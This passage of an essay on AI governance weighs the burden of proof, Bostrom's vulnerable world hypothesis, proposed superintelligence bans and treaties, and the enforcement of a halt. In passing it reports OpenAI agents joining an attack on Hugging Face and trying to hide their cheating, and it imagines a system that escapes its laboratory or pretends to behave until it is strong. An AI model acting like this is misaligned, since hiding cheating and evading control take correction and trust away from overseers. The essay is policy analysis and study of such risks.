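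The first two premises have some support. *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, argues that highly capable models need so much investment that funding would stop without a believable prospect of profit. Companies therefore launch products partly to convince investors that the next model will be profitable. As for the hurry, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes AI company leaders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition.

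The best reply is that customers' money pays for stronger models only where the law lets companies build them. A government could cap training and leave existing products on sale, and companies would then compete on price and reliability. Closing the market might not end the race. The United States built the first atomic bomb without paying customers, and a state that wants powerful AI for its army can fund it from taxes.

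So the argument doesn't show that wide access must end, but it does count against any version of Premise 5 in which the rules apply only at release. Sales of a harmless model help pay for a later, dangerous one, and a laboratory forbidden to sell the dangerous model still has it. Keeping the market for AI models without a race to build dangerous ones therefore requires limits on what companies train.

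### The burden of proof

Such limits raise the question of who bears the burden of proof. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an influential answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that older ethics dealt mainly with acts whose effects were close by and soon visible, but that modern technology can change the conditions of life for people not yet born, in ways we can't fully foresee. Jonas concluded that when the stakes are this high, a forecast of disaster should count for more than a forecast of benefit. He accepted that people may gamble with their own goods, and sometimes with part of what belongs to others, but not with the existence of humanity.

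He modelled responsibility on a parent's duty to a newborn child, who can't bargain, consent or give anything in return. Future generations are in the same position. He also observed that countless mistakes are tolerable in evolution because it moves in small steps, whereas technology moves in very large ones.

Applied to AI, the argument is that society often learns whether a harm is bounded only after release. The first month after GLM-5.3 came out looked calm, but a flood of reported hacks followed, and by then nobody could withdraw the weights. The developer knows the model best and gains most from releasing it, so the developer should have to show beforehand that the harm is bounded. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, explained the call in these terms. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a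 Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes him as saying that it is not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures, given that developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction.

Medicine shows how much this burden can achieve. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, began refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because the company's evidence was too weak. She couldn't prove that it was dangerous, but she didn't have to. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the new rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients. Some of the missing drugs would presumably have saved lives.

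Critics of the burden of proof reply that nobody can prove a model will never do something, so a literal demand for proof amounts to a ban. Drug regulators avoid this problem by asking for particular trials, starting with a few volunteers. People can also sometimes know a limit on harm in advance. For example, a bank that delays large transfers caps the loss from each fraud, whichever model the thief used.

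A sensible burden would therefore depend on how much the developer could still fix if something went wrong. It should be heavier for open weights than for a hosted service, and heaviest for training a system that might resist being shut down, because the risk may not be limited to a few volunteers at first. If such a system escaped during its first trial, everyone would be exposed. Jonas's rule fits that case well but is a poor fit for an ordinary chatbot. Like the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, it also doesn't specify how believable a forecast of disaster has to be.

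### A world in which a few people could destroy much

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between sheets of glass. Real nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. If they were this easy to make, nearly everybody would still refrain from using them, but a few people would not, and cities could hardly survive. Humanity avoided this by luck rather than care, because nobody knew before doing the research how hard the bomb would be to make.

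The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes, no one can reliably enforce global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and the table adds a possible AI case for each.

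| Type | How devastation happens | Possible AI case | Effect of public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A model guides an amateur in making a contagious virus | Makes it much more likely |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using their destructive power first | A state attacks before a rival completes a decisive AI system | Small |
| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | People and companies hand over decisions to AI one by one | Makes it more likely |
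| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A laboratory trains a system that escapes its control | Small at first, since a laboratory would probably get there before the public |

Type 1 is so serious for open access because a large user base is likely to include someone who would use such a capability to kill as many people as possible. If one person in ten million would do so, a service with a billion users has about 100 of them, while a group of 10,000 specialists has only about a 1-in-1,000 chance of including even one. If one attacker is enough, the benefits to the other users do little to offset the risk.

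Altman accepts this reasoning for biological weapons, so the dispute is about how much of AI it covers. Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The best reply is that society can withhold one capability without withholding AI altogether. A hosted service can refuse to help with viruses and still help with tax returns, and a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and skill, which others can control. This reply is good for hosted access but much weaker for open weights, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model, and one of the hundred needs to succeed only once. For type 1 dangers, the critics are right that wide access to the capability itself is unacceptable, whatever its benefits.

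### Who decides what is acceptable

The people who call certain harms acceptable often profit from the activity that causes them, suffer little of the harm, and hold most of the evidence. Critics conclude that these people's judgement shouldn't settle which harms are acceptable. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as objecting that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

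The motor industry once worked that way. From 1925, Robert Kehoe, a doctor paid by the makers of leaded petrol, argued that they should stop selling it only if someone showed that it harmed the public. For decades, those companies funded most of the research that could have shown the harm. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

A defender of Altman can correctly answer that having an interest doesn't make a claim false, and that more than a billion users also benefit from AI without anyone thinking this disqualifies their opinions. But other people can check a company's claim only if they can see the evidence. Sterri and Skjelbred expect those who profit from AI to describe a fatal accident as a technical glitch that they can fix. OpenAI deserves some credit for calling its July intrusion a warning shot, but it was outsiders who found its agents'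 messages on a German wiki. The conflict of interest is a strong argument for independent inspectors and for public bodies to set the tolerance, but it does little to show whether they should set it high or low.

### What the critics propose

The best-known proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed it.

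Hardin lists an unusual mixture of signatories. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made modern AI possible; the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Mike Mullen, formerly the country's most senior military officer; Prince Harry; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The statement would not restrict today's public AI. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and its preamble is favorable toward innovative AI tools. Several signatories want faster work on tools for medicine. But the statement doesn't propose a threshold, an enforcer or a test for consensus, which is probably one reason so many different people could sign it.

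Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI through training and cannot choose its aims, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have aims its developers did not intend. It would take the resources people need to live, and would be too capable for people to stop. Humanity could not learn from this failure, as it does from failures in other fields, because nobody would survive it. They therefore call for a worldwide halt, and suggest making it illegal to keep more than about eight of the most advanced 2024 AI chips without international monitoring.

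Four of their colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100-class chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had spent many years successfully solving alignment problems.

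Under this treaty, people could keep using existing AI, so access would stay wide, but at roughly the level available when the treaty took effect. A hospital might run a large downloaded model privately, since 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each. With approval, a developer could still train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens of text. But nobody could train another model like Llama 3.1 405B, which took 38 times the permitted compute, or DeepSeek's V3, which took three times the limit.

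### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced the plan earlier that month, he cited the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents participated and tried to hide their cheating.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines this as any system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its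 full staff and clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. It is less clear whether the bill would affect AI that the public already uses. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar issued before the bill's text, covers systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models on sale today might meet that description. Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include the ability to deceive humans, and models that the public already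 uses can do that. The second definition, about disempowering humanity, is much better because it specifies the danger that society should refuse under Premise 4.

Multiple employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and had not passed by early December. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

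### The power to enforce a halt

A halt has to be global to last, and someone has to enforce it. Enforcement would be more intrusive for AI chips than for uranium, which supporters often cite because international inspectors have tracked it for decades without becoming tyrants. Uranium has only a few large-scale uses, and inspectors can monitor a power station without monitoring what people do with the electricity. AI chips are useful for almost anything that needs heavy computing, so an authority that must know what every large group of chips is doing will learn a good deal about the hospitals, banks and newspapers that use them. If the authority can also switch the chips off, whoever captures it gains great power over everyone else, and a dictatorship that controlled the world's computing this way might never fall.

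Scher and colleagues try to limit the intrusion. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips from a few manufacturers, so inspectors could focus on large sites and leave small ones alone. Such inspections are much less alarming than the surveillance Bostrom imagines for a world where weapons of mass destruction are easy to make, with everyone wearing a tag that contains cameras and microphones.

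But better methods reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. If the requirement kept halving every eight months, it would fall 64-fold in four years. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would then have to drop to about 1.6 × 10²² to keep the same ability out of reach, which is close to the level below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. Governments already restrict some nuclear research, but many more people want to write software than to enrich uranium.

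Enforcement therefore becomes more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. If an AI takeover and a permanent tyranny are equally bad, a halt that cut the chance of a takeover from 10% to 2% would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of such a tyranny by less than eight percentage points. Inspecting a few hundred data centres for three years could plausibly meet that condition, but policing software research for fifty years might not.

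The other difficulty with a pause is that rivals could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. An American pause might gain somewhat more time if Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models, as US officials allege of Moonshot. The Sanders–Casar bill would start the pause in the United States and direct the new department to seek international agreements. President Trump, who would have to negotiate them, told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

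The draft treaty would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against a country that refused to stop, and would allow other means of disrupting its work if those failed. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such an attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Supporters answer that countries have avoided war over arms control for decades because each understood what the others would not tolerate. A similar understanding about AI would depend on governments agreeing about the danger, which they do not yet do.

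### Learning from small failures

A halt would also take away chances to learn from accidents while they are still small. If the public keeps its present AI, people would go on discovering how those models fail, so the loss would be limited to what can be learned only from stronger models.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take the value of early accidents much further and argue that preventing them may increase the eventual disaster. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They reason about AI in the same way:

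1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

It follows that we should not make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and ask which premise to give up. An optimist denies that failure is certain. The philosophers reply that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that controlling AI almost perfectly is far harder than causing damage. Others hope to limit the damage when AI fails, or think the wider benefits of safety measures outweigh a worse first accident.

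The argument still holds if its first premise is weakened somewhat. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one 100 million. Safety work that postpones the failure then saves lives on average only if it also cuts the chance of the late failure below 1 in 10,000. But this calculation assumes that an early accident would rule out a later one. The developer responsible might try again, and other developers might carry on regardless. An early accident would prevent a later one only if it persuaded people to stop, or at least to develop AI differently.

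Cappelen and Hawthorne made that step explicit in another paper, written with Simon Goldstein, which suggests using accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, who also want a ban, doubt that this is right or would work. Letting people come to serious harm is hard to justify when the ban may never happen or may prove unnecessary. A small accident might not alarm people enough to win their support, and a very large one could come too late for a ban to help. There might be no warning at all if a dangerous system behaved well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

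Their alternative is to let automation destroy jobs quickly, then turn workers' anger into demands for a ban. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power instead. The plan also seems to require some campaigners to speed up automation while others organise its victims, and it would collapse if the public found out.

The events of 2026 partly support the idea that accidents change minds. After the attack on Hugging Face, Amodei called for pacing and Sanders for a ban. But Congress could have had much of the same warning if OpenAI had stopped the attack and published what its agents had tried to do.
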